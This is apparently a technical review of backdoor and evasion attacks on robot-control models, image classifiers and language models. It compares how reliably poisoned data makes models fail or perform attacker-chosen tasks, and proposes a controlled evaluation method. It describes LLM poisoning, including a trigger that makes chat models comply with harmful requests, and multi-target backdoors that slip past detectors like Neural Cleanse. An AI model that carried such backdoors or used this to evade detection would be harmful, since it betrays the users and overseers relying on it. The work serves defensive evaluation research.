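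The table shows five of the attacks, with results averaged over the four task groups. UADA and FreezeVLA are evasion attacks. UADA puts a computed patch in the camera's view. The researchers could not run it on π0-fast, which encodes actions differently.

| Attack | Type | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | Evasion | User's task fails | 100% | 39.45% | – |
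| BadVLA, digital trigger | Backdoor | User's task fails | 100% | 99.50% | 98.75% |
| FreezeVLA | Evasion | Arm stays still | 95.40% | 73.32% | 59.80% |
| TabVLA, image and text trigger | Backdoor | Arm stays still | 95.00% | 92.25% | 93.25% |
| BackdoorVLA | Backdoor | Attacker's task completed | 75.35% | 51.63% | 48.23% |

UADA and BadVLA have the same untargeted score on OpenVLA because both make the robot fail every time. An attacker who only wanted failures would therefore have no reason to tamper with this model. On SpatialVLA, BadVLA's backdoor is far more reliable than UADA, which supports the earlier argument that backdoors are most useful against models that resist evasion.

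The difference on SpatialVLA may be even larger than it looks. Li and colleagues warn that some failures may come from the model's limitations rather than the attack. Their SpatialVLA models with the BackdoorVLA backdoor failed 39% of tasks without a trigger, almost exactly UADA's score. An unaltered SpatialVLA may well fail less often, but much of UADA's apparent success is probably ordinary failure. BadVLA's 99.50% is too high to explain this way.

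BackdoorVLA's scores are the lowest of the three backdoors because its test is the hardest. The attacker replaces the actions in 4% of the training demonstrations with those of a different task. The trigger combines a popcorn container in the scene with the word "magic" in the instruction. The attack's success rate on OpenVLA ranged from 100% on the Object tasks to 19.2% on the Long tasks. Without a trigger, the backdoored OpenVLA completed 76.6% of the Long tasks, so it could usually do long tasks but had not reliably learned the attacker's. SpatialVLA completed only 19% of the Long tasks without a trigger, so an attack on it is unlikely to succeed much more often than that on long tasks.

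The attacker also chooses the task in advance. To make a real robot arm behave in two different ways, Li and colleagues trained two backdoored models, one that put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish can and one that put it on a plate. Neither model would let the attacker switch between the two behaviours at the time of use, whereas Marksman allows such switching between image labels.

Li and colleagues argue that backdoors suit this kind of control better than evasion, because training can teach a model actions it couldn't perform before. They didn't test this directly, since they took the attacker's tasks from the same benchmark and didn't measure how often an evasion attack could produce a whole task. BackdoorVLA worked best with the trigger word alone, succeeding 86.35% of the time on OpenVLA, compared with 50.35% for the trigger object alone. But an attacker who can edit the instruction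 could type in the task they want, so the hidden word is useful mainly if someone checks the instructions or if the attacker can get the user to include it.

TabVLA also has a target, but on a finer scale: the attacker wants the robot to open its gripper, and it does. The paper's original title calls this a targeted attack, whereas Li and colleagues group it with attacks that cause failures or static behaviour. (DropVLA, which has the same lead author and the same triggers, appears to be a later version of TabVLA.) Both descriptions are reasonable, because the attacker controls one of the seven numbers but not what happens afterwards, and dropping a knife may be all they want. Counting how often the arm stays still is a poor measure of this kind of control, because it doesn't count a robot that drops an object and keeps moving as a success, even though the robot has done what the attacker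 wanted.

### Failing one task and completing another

In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) designed GoBA to make robots perform specific actions, since most earlier backdoors only made them fail. The trigger is an ordinary object in the scene, and the instruction doesn't change. In the *TMT* paper's test on a real robot arm, the user asked for a carrot in a pot, but an eggplant on the table made the robot pick up a knife instead. *BEAT* describes a similar attack on robot planning agents, in which an object in the scene makes the agent follow a multi-step plan chosen by the attacker.

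In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of success for several backdoors. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations. For each combination of model and task group, they ran 500 attempts with the trigger and 500 without it. In most groups, the attacker's task was to pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate or in a basket.

On the Goal tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, GoBA made the robot fail the user's task 94.2% of the time but complete the attacker's task only 35.6% of the time. In at least 58.6% of attempts, the robot completed neither task, so an attacker who looked only at how often the user's task failed would greatly overestimate their control over the robot.

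Failure rates are also hard to interpret without a clean model to compare against. The next table shows how often the robots failed the user's task under three conditions, and how often GoBA achieved the attacker's goal.

| Model and tasks | Clean model fails, trigger in view | GoBA model fails, no trigger | GoBA model fails, trigger in view | GoBA completes attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
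| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 5.8% | 9.8% | 94.2% | 35.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 7.8% | 41.8% | 43.4% | 4.8% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 28.0% | 29.4% | 94.4% | 11.8% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 56.0% | 55.2% | 96.2% | 6.2% |

The first and last rows have similar failure rates with the trigger, 94.2% and 96.2%. But the clean OpenVLA model already failed 56.0% of the Long tasks. Compared with the clean model, the attack raised the failure rate by 88.4 percentage points in the first row and only 40.2 in the last.

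Subtraction measures how many extra failures an attack causes, which can make an attack on a weak model look less effective than it is. The clean OpenVLA model completed only 44% of the Long tasks, so no attack could have raised the failure rate by more than 44 points. Division, as in the *BadVLA* formula, measures how much of the robot's ability the attack destroys. GoBA's 40.2 points represent 91% of the tasks that the model would otherwise have completed. The same calculation gives 94% for the first row, so the two attacks look alike again.

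In the second row, the trigger added only 1.6 of the 35.6 points of failure that remain after subtraction. Most of the damage came from training on the poisoned data, since the GoBA model failed nearly as often without the trigger. A user would probably notice a model that fails 41.8% of its ordinary tasks. GoBA does not always perform this poorly. In the *TMT* tests, it left 95.0% of the Long tasks intact without the trigger and only 0.4% with it. Huang and colleagues note that existing attacks hit their targets more often when the attacker can poison more data.

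The last column hardly needs correcting because clean models never completed the attacker's task in any of the 16 combinations of model and task group. A robot may drop a cup by accident, but it is very unlikely to pick up the wrong object and set it down on the right plate. Even a low rate of targeted success is therefore much stronger evidence of a backdoor than failure is.

The measured success of a targeted attack depends on which stage of the task counts as success. Huang and colleagues divided the attacker's task into approaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it and leaving it stably in place. For the last stage on the Spatial tasks, the object had to stay nearly still on the plate for 12 consecutive steps, with its centre within about 5 centimetres of the plate's. With every backdoor they tested, the robot nearly always approached the trigger object. GoBA's success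 rate then fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting and releasing, and BackdoorVLA's fell by 45.0 between releasing and stable placement. Their final scores on OpenVLA-OFT were 7.6% and 14.8%, respectively. An attacker who only needed the robot to pick something up would have had far more control than these scores suggest.

Differences in scoring and setup may also help explain why BackdoorVLA averaged 75.35% on OpenVLA in Li and colleagues' tests but 10.6% in Huang and colleagues' tests. Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data instead of 4%, but Li and colleagues still reached 61% with 2%. Huang and colleagues also adapted the attack to their own trigger objects and tasks, and tested it as a competitor to their own method, which averaged 78.2%.

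Aiming at a target didn't make these attacks worse at causing failures. GoBA disrupted 94.2% of attempts on OpenVLA across the four groups of tasks and 79.5% on OpenVLA-OFT. BadVLA, which aims only to disrupt, reached 91.2% and 75.9% in the same comparison. As with BadBone's fixed relabelling rule, a model seems to learn a consistent target more easily than disorder, even if the attacker doesn't care what the target is.

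Huang and colleagues also tested their own backdoor on a real robot arm. They ran each of four tasks 20 times with the trigger, a blue cup, and 20 times without it. The attacker wanted the robot to put the cup on a white plate without grasping the objects in the user's task. With the cup present, the robot failed the user's task in 72 of 80 attempts. It reached the attacker's goal in 46 of those and achieved neither goal in the other 26.

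The backdoored robot failed 32 of 80 attempts without the cup, so the trigger added 40 of the 72 failures seen with it. A robot trained without the backdoor failed 30 of 80, but Huang and colleagues didn't report testing it with the cup in view, so the cup's effect as a distraction is unknown. On the hardest task, the trigger raised the backdoored robot's failure rate only from 70% to 90%, but the robot completed the attacker's task in 70% of triggered attempts, compared with 30% for the user's task without the trigger.

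Disruption also seems easier to detect in robots. The TMT detector learns what a model's internal activity looks like during normal work. On tasks it hadn't been trained on, it caught 100% of attempts with BadVLA's trigger, 83.4% with GoBA's and 73.6% with DropVLA's. TrustVLA, another detector, had seen normal examples of all the tasks and caught 100%, 18.6% and 10.0%, respectively. BadVLA works by making the model's internal activity abnormal when the trigger is present, while GoBA makes the robot perform ordinary grasping movements towards the wrong object. With image classifiers, by contrast, scattered errors helped the attacker evade STRIP, which checks for an unchanging output.

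### Gibberish and specified text

A backdoor can also make a language model fail without letting the attacker choose a particular output. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the training text to make models write gibberish when a prompt contains a trigger. After further training to make them helpful and safe, the models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts.

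Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much poisoned text such an attack needs as models grow. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of the start of an ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

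To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard it is to predict each token from the text before it, so it is low for fluent prose and high for gibberish. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

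The random tokens have the same effect as random labels in an image dataset. Training minimizes the loss on them by giving every token in the vocabulary an equal probability after the trigger. The attacker can make the text meaningless but can't choose which meaningless text appears. CUBA's attacker similarly chooses a set of labels and leaves the selection to chance, but here the set contains almost every possible string. The attack is still useful to someone who wants to make a service unusable.

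For a backdoor that produces specified content, *Phantasia* (2026), a paper on models that write about images, gives a formal definition. If $q$ is the user's question and $T(x)$ is the image with the trigger, the model should produce

$$f(T(x), q) = s_{1:i} \oplus s_{\text{target}} \oplus s_{i+1:L}$$

where $s$ is an ordinary answer of $L$ tokens, $s_{\text{target}}$ is the attacker's text, and $\oplus$ joins the pieces together. The attacker's text may appear anywhere in the answer or replace it entirely. Targeted success is then the share of triggered answers that contain it. A clean model will almost never write a long, unusual sentence by chance, but it may well write a common word, so the comparison with a clean model matters more when the target is short.

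Perplexity would miss a backdoor that inserts a fluent advertisement into a model's answers, because the model may have the same perplexity as a clean one even though the attacker has chosen every word of the advertisement. A search for the advertisement would give a score of zero to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. For a classifier, researchers can calculate an attack's targeted and untargeted success from the same list of labels, but for text they need to decide in advance what to look for.

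Souly and colleagues studied two other backdoors that give the attacker more control than the gibberish attack does. In the first, the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They describe this as a targeted shift in what the model writes, rather than the collapse that the gibberish attack causes. The attacker chooses the language but not the topic. The researchers installed this backdoor in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and counted how often the triggered text changed language. They also checked that similar-looking triggers didn't cause the switch. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The success rate declined slowly when training continued on clean text.

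In the second, the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The researchers installed the backdoor by fine-tuning two existing chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo. An attacker who writes the prompt can choose the output each time, because the request determines what the answer is about. One fixed trigger is enough, unlike with an image classifier, because the attacker can change the request instead.

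These experiments don't establish whether making a model produce specified text takes more poisoning than making it produce gibberish. The three backdoors involved different models and stages of training, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples. They also didn't test whether the backdoors they installed in early training would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

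## How an evaluation can tell the three apart

Several of the experiments above are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't try the trigger on a clean model, or counted wrong labels without checking which ones appeared. An evaluator can avoid both problems in a single experiment by giving a clean model and an altered model four versions of the same inputs, then checking whether each output is wrong and whether it is the requested label.

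### Two models and four kinds of input

The clean model should have the same architecture and training procedure as the altered one, and the same training data without the poison. If an evaluator received the altered model from someone else and cannot reproduce its training, the best substitute is a group of clean models trained for the same task. Such a group also shows how much clean models differ from one another.

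Both models classify the same test inputs in four forms:

- unchanged
- with the trigger
- with an arbitrary pattern of the same size
- with a pattern of the same size that an evasion attack has optimised

The unchanged inputs give each model's ordinary error rate. An altered model may be worse at its task overall, like the robot model that failed almost as often without the trigger as with it. An evaluator who looked only at triggered inputs would blame the trigger for those errors.

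Testing the trigger on a clean model shows what it does without a backdoor. A sticker, for example, can change a prediction by hiding part of a sign. Huang and colleagues' positive triggers produced the requested label on a clean model about three quarters of the time.

The arbitrary pattern shows whether the altered model responds to this particular trigger or to any disturbance. It shouldn't resemble the trigger too closely. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a patch in one position and tested them with the same patch elsewhere. When the training patch was in the top left corner, a patch in the top right could still activate the backdoor, but patches in the bottom corners couldn't. An evaluator who used a shifted copy of the trigger as the arbitrary pattern might therefore wrongly conclude that any patch works. Several unrelated patterns with the same area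 and contrast as the trigger would be safer.

The optimised pattern shows how much an attacker could achieve without altering the model. The comparison is fair only if the pattern is subject to the same limits as the trigger. If the trigger is a patch in a fixed place, the evasion attack may change only those pixels, and if it is faint noise, the evasion attack gets the same maximum change per pixel. A fixed trigger should be compared with one universal pattern, and a trigger computed for each image, as in Marksman, with a perturbation computed for each image. The evaluator should run the search twice, first for a pattern that causes any error and then for one that produces the requested label.

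The evaluator should also run the search separately on each model. On the altered model, the search may rediscover the trigger, so only the clean model's result measures what evasion can do alone. The altered model's result also helps check the search. The trigger satisfies the limits, so if the search on the altered model does worse than the trigger, it hasn't found the best pattern, and it may have fallen short on the clean model too.

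### Requested labels, queries and repeated training

The evaluator has to record the requested label before seeing any outputs, because otherwise they could mistake the most common wrong label for the target. Even then, the output can match a single request by luck. The architectural backdoor described earlier made a network identify every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith. An attacker who happened to request Will Smith would have appeared to control the output.

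Varying the request makes it very unlikely that the result matches by chance. To test a backdoor with one fixed label, the evaluator installs it several times and draws a new target label at random each time. With ten classes and five training runs, labels unrelated to the requests would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching all five targets. For a fixed mapping, the evaluator draws a new mapping for each run.

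If the attacker is supposed to be able to choose the label at the time of use, the evaluator can request a random wrong label for each input while keeping the model fixed. With $K$ classes, an attack whose output does not depend on the requested label succeeds by chance at most $1/(K-1)$ of the time.

The chance level for a fixed label is less obvious, because classifiers make some mistakes much more often than others. A network may well label many damaged pictures of cats as dogs without an attacker. The evaluator can compare how often "dog" appears when the attacker requested it with how often it appears when the attacker requested another label.

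Some attackers learn which label a trigger produces by testing it on the victim's model. The evaluator should count these queries, exclude the inputs used for them from the scoring, and report the success rate with no queries and after, for example, 10 or 100. The evaluator should also count the evasion attacker's queries, since it isn't fair to compare a search that uses 10,000 queries with a trigger that needs none.

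Finally, the evaluator has to repeat the training. Wu and colleagues observe that an attack's success often varies a lot when researchers repeat it with a different random selection of poisoned images. Defences add more variation. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran a set of defences ten times each against the same attack. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the attack's success rate varied widely for more than half.

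### Decision rules

Let $U$ be the untargeted success rate, which for unchanged inputs is just the ordinary error rate. The number of errors that the trigger causes because of the alteration is

$$\Delta_U = \big[U_{\text{altered}}(\text{trigger}) - U_{\text{altered}}(\text{unchanged})\big] - \big[U_{\text{clean}}(\text{trigger}) - U_{\text{clean}}(\text{unchanged})\big]$$

The first bracket is the trigger's effect on the altered model, and the second is its effect on the clean one. Subtracting within each bracket removes the model's ordinary errors. If the clean model already fails on most triggered inputs, $\Delta_U$ can't be large, so the evaluator should publish all four rates as well as $\Delta_U$.

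The targeted success rate then separates controllable from uncontrollable backdoors.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The trigger works about equally well on both models | Evasion |
| Errors rise only on the altered model, and the requested label is no more common than chance | Uncontrollable backdoor |
| As above, but one unrequested label dominates | Uncontrollable backdoor with a predictable output |
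| The requested label is far more common than chance and than on the clean model | Controllable backdoor |
| Arbitrary patterns raise errors on the altered model as much as the trigger does | A fragile model, with no evidence of a backdoor |

The evaluator can define "about equally well" in advance as a difference within a set margin, such as five percentage points, and conclude that the effect is evasion only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the trigger works by evasion alone, because a small experiment can easily miss a real one.

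A constant label that nobody requested, like Model B's in the earlier example, needs its own entry because the two standard scores don't show it. An attacker who learns the label can use the backdoor whenever that label suits them. To fill in the entry, the evaluator can use half of the triggered inputs to find the most common wrong label for each true class, and the other half to measure how often that label appears. Grouping the inputs by true class also reveals an accidental mapping, in which each class has its own predictable wrong label.

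Many real attacks will be mixed. If a trigger works fairly often on a clean model and much more often on the altered one, the attack combines evasion with a backdoor, and the results should include both success rates. If the requested label appears half the time and other wrong labels make up the rest, the attacker has partial control. Results that average the success rate over labels should also give the lowest and highest rates. A real backdoor can also be redundant, if an optimised pattern works just as well on the clean model.

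The rules need more than two classes to distinguish all the cases, since with two, untargeted and targeted success are the same number.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to know what a small patch does to a ten-class image model. They train five clean models and five altered ones, and draw a requested label at random for each altered model. They pair each clean model with an altered one and score both for the same label. The test set has 100 images per class, and the evaluator leaves out the requested class, so each model is tested on 900 images.

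The table shows averages over the five runs. In the last row, the columns for any error come from an untargeted search and the columns for the requested label come from a targeted one.

| Input | Clean model, any error | Clean model, requested label | Altered model, any error | Altered model, requested label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6% | 0.7% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Arbitrary patch | 9% | 1.0% | 11% | 1.2% |
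| Trigger patch | 10% | 1.1% | 88% | 62% |
| Optimised patch | 48% | 31% | 91% | 70% |

The trigger raises the altered model's error rate by 81 points and the clean model's by 4, so $\Delta_U$ is 77 points. Arbitrary patches have only a small effect on either model. The altered model therefore has a backdoor that responds to this trigger.

The attacker's requested label is assigned to 62% of the images, and another 26% get a different wrong label. If the attacker had no control, these 88% would be spread over the nine wrong labels, and the requested label would get about 10% on average. The backdoor is therefore controllable, but imperfectly.

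To see how certain this is, the evaluator looks at the separate runs. The requested label appeared on 54%, 58%, 63%, 66% and 69% of triggered images in the altered models, and on 1.0%, 1.2%, 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.1% in the matching clean models. The differences have a mean of 60.9 points and a standard deviation of 6.0. Assuming that they follow roughly a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval is

$$60.9 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{6.0}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 60.9 \pm 7.5$$

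or about 53 to 68 points. The factor 2.78 is the standard one for five runs. The whole interval is far above zero, and even its lower end is far above the 10% that chance would give.

All the images in a run share one model, so testing more of them doesn't show how the next training run will turn out. Treating the 4,500 triggered images as independent tests would therefore give a misleadingly small margin of about 1.4 points around the 62%.

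The last row shows what the attacker gains by tampering with the model. Without tampering, an evasion attacker with an optimised patch gets the requested label on 31% of images, and the backdoor doubles that rate. An attacker who only wants errors gains proportionally less, because the error rate rises from 48% to 88%.

If the table had shown the requested label on only 10% of triggered images in the altered models, the backdoor would be uncontrollable, even with the same 88% error rate. If the trigger had produced the requested label on 60% of images in the clean models too, nearly all of its success would come from evasion.

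### What published evaluations measure

*BackdoorBench* covers three of the eight combinations of model and input. Wu and colleagues report the accuracy of both clean and backdoored models on unchanged images. For backdoored models on triggered images, they report targeted success and triggered accuracy. Their main evaluation tests 12 attacks against 16 defences, using four datasets, four architectures and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%.

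None of the benchmark's five scores measures how a clean model responds to the trigger, or how well an evasion attack of the same size would work. The tests with moved patches come closest to an arbitrary-pattern control, but Wu and colleagues designed them to test how far a trigger can vary and still work. The benchmark implements 20 attacks, including *BadNets*, *WaNet* and Marksman, which lets the attacker pick any label. It defines attack success in terms of a single target class, so the score has no natural value for a backdoor whose errors are spread across classes.

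Abad and colleagues found larger gaps in the wider literature when they examined 183 papers on defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported an attack success rate for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but accuracy on clean images for only about 48% and 39%. The review doesn't list triggered accuracy among the common measures. Many papers also omit the attack's success rate without the defence, and most don't discuss how the defence affects a model that hasn't been attacked.

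The review recommends testing defences on unattacked models and repeating every experiment. Its own experiments, of which there are more than 3,000, include tests on unattacked models and repeated runs. They cover five attacks: *BadNets*, *WaNet*, Blended (which overlays a faint image), Narcissus (which leaves the training labels correct) and AdvDoor. In its standard form, none of these lets the attacker choose a new label for each input or is designed to cause scattered errors.

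AdvDoor shows why the trigger should also be tested on a clean model. Its trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, which can also fool a clean model, so some of its success may be evasion. On CIFAR-100, it produced the target label between 95.8% and 99.96% of the time, depending on the architecture. But the review's table of results without defences lists attack success on clean models as not applicable, so readers can't use the table to tell how much of that success came from the backdoor and how much from evasion.

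Some of the review's charts do include unpoisoned models that a defence has processed. On CIFAR-100, these models gave the target label to at most 0.8% of the triggered images, close to the 1% expected by chance. The charts average over attacks and don't show which triggers are included in the figures for unpoisoned models, so they don't settle the question about AdvDoor.

The same charts include an example of a label that nobody chose. On ImageNet, unpoisoned models repaired with neural attention distillation had an average attack success rate of 50%. They classified only 0.1% of clean images correctly, which is the accuracy a model gets on 1,000 equally common classes by giving every image the same label. The repair probably destroyed these models, leaving each with a single label that happened to be the target in about half of the runs. Without the clean accuracy, the 50% would suggest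 a moderately successful backdoor in models that had none.

### Why many defences need a fixed target

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known trigger inversion method in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They define a backdoor in a classifier as something that sends arbitrary inputs to "the same specific target label", and they base their method on that definition.

The pattern that Neural Cleanse computes for each label $t$ consists of a mask $m$, which sets how strongly it covers each pixel, and colours $\Delta$. The search minimises

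$$\sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

The first term rewards patterns that produce label $t$, and the second penalises large ones. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern produces $t$ on more than 99% of the images. Making a clean model classify every kind of image as a stop sign should take a fairly large pattern. If the model has a backdoor for "stop sign", a pattern about the size of the trigger is enough.

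The result is one pattern size per label. Neural Cleanse takes the median size and divides each label's distance from it by a measure of the typical distance. If a label's pattern is unusually small and this ratio exceeds 2, the method flags the label. In the original tests, the ratio was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for their clean counterparts. In a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that no attacker had targeted.

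The comparison between labels works only if most labels have no backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this by installing separate triggers for more and more labels. Detection worked with backdoors for up to 3 of 10 digits and 24 of 65 faces, but became very difficult with more than 8 of 43 traffic signs. The search still recovered a trigger for every affected label, but there were so many small patterns that none stood out. Even when all 43 traffic signs had a backdoor, retraining the model to ignore every recovered pattern cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

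A single trigger with several targets is harder to detect, because the search looks for a pattern that pushes all images into one label. A trigger that sends cats to "ship" and trucks to "bird" doesn't do that. The *Neural Cleanse* paper suggests searching for a pattern for each pair of true class and target, and this worked for a backdoor affecting one pair of digits. A trigger that sends each of ten classes to a wrong label would affect ten of the 90 pairs, few enough that they might still stand out. But the search would take about ten times as long, and some pairs, such as cats and dogs, may need only small patterns even in a model without a backdoor.

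Scattered errors don't favour any pair. A defender could instead search for the smallest pattern that makes the model wrong, whatever label results. This search would also find universal perturbations in clean models, and comparing labels wouldn't help, so the defender would have to compare the pattern's size with the sizes needed in other models. A constant label that nobody chose is easier to detect, because trigger inversion works the same way whether or not an attacker picked the label.

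In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) explain that trigger inversion for language models also has to try possible target labels. They found that detectors that did well on a standard benchmark often missed backdoors trained more or less intensively than usual.

### Results with several targets

The all-to-X attacks described earlier are the clearest test of how much defences depend on a fixed label. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded on CIFAR-10 after each of six defences, averaged over five runs. Wang and colleagues (not the Neural Cleanse team) presented these results at the AAAI 2026 conference. The results are for ordinary mappings, before the researchers optimised them.

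| Target labels | No defence | Neural Cleanse | ABL | V&B | IBD | SCALE-UP | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 12.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 46.6% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 51.6% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 86.4% | 79.0% | 85.4% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 5.8% |

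Neural Cleanse became useless once the attack had two targets. ABL, which looks for training images that the model learns unusually fast, did almost as badly. With one target, the loss on poisoned images fell quickly at the start of training, but with ten it stayed above the loss on clean images. V&B, which relies on a similar difference in learning speed, still worked against two targets but not eight. IBD and SCALE-UP, which look for predictions that stay the same when the defender amplifies parts of the model or the image, got steadily worse as the number of targets grew.

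Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, is the exception. It failed against the two-target attack but cut the ten-target attack's success rate to 5.8%. With eight targets, the success rate averaged 47.1% over five runs with a standard deviation of 40 points, so the defence probably worked in some runs and failed completely in others. The comparison reports only targeted success, so it doesn't show whether the pruned models classified the triggered images correctly or gave them other wrong labels.

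The number of targets may not be the only reason. In the extended version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also tested IBD against One-to-N, which uses a different patch strength for each target. After the defence, the attack's success rate stayed below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets. They explain that One-to-N amounts to several single-target backdoors in one model, each with the weakness that IBD exploits. But they report only the success rates after the defence, and One-to-N had little success with many labels in other researchers' tests. Part of the difference may therefore come from One-to-N being a weaker attack.

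### Scores for defences

A defence can take away the attacker's choice of label, stop the errors, or do both, and a single score can hide the difference. *BackdoorBench* has two summary scores that illustrate this. Let $\Delta S$ be the fall in targeted success after the defence, $\Delta R$ the rise in triggered accuracy, and $\Delta A$ the fall in accuracy on clean images. The defence effectiveness rate and the robust improvement rate are

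$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta S) - \max(0,\Delta A) + 1}{2}, \qquad \text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta R) - \max(0,\Delta A) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 on both DER and RIR. A defence can lower targeted success from 100% to zero, with no loss of clean accuracy, while every triggered image still gets some other wrong label. That defence scores a perfect 1 on DER but still only 0.5 on RIR.

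DER is even less suitable for an uncontrollable backdoor. If the errors spread evenly over nine wrong labels, the targeted success rate for any one label is about 11% before the defence. A perfect repair can lower this by only 11 points, which gives a DER of 0.56, barely above the score for doing nothing. If the same repair raises triggered accuracy from zero to 90%, its RIR is 0.95.

For a backdoor with a fixed label, a defence paper should report targeted success, accuracy on triggered inputs and accuracy on clean inputs. For a backdoor with a fixed mapping, it should score each input against that input's own target. Counting any target label as a success would score a ten-target attack as if it were untargeted, since every label is a target for some class.

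If the attacker can pick any label, the paper should report the highest attack success rate for any single label as well as the average over labels. A defence that blocks 99 labels out of 100 has an excellent average, but the attacker will use the one that still works.

The main score for an uncontrollable backdoor is accuracy on triggered inputs, compared with a clean model's accuracy on the same inputs. The paper should also report how often the most common wrong label appears before and after the defence, because a partial repair could reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones easier to predict.

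When the trigger also works as an evasion attack, as positive triggers do, the paper should report the attack's success rate after the defence next to its success rate on a clean model. The defence could get below the clean model's rate only by making the model more robust than one that was never poisoned.
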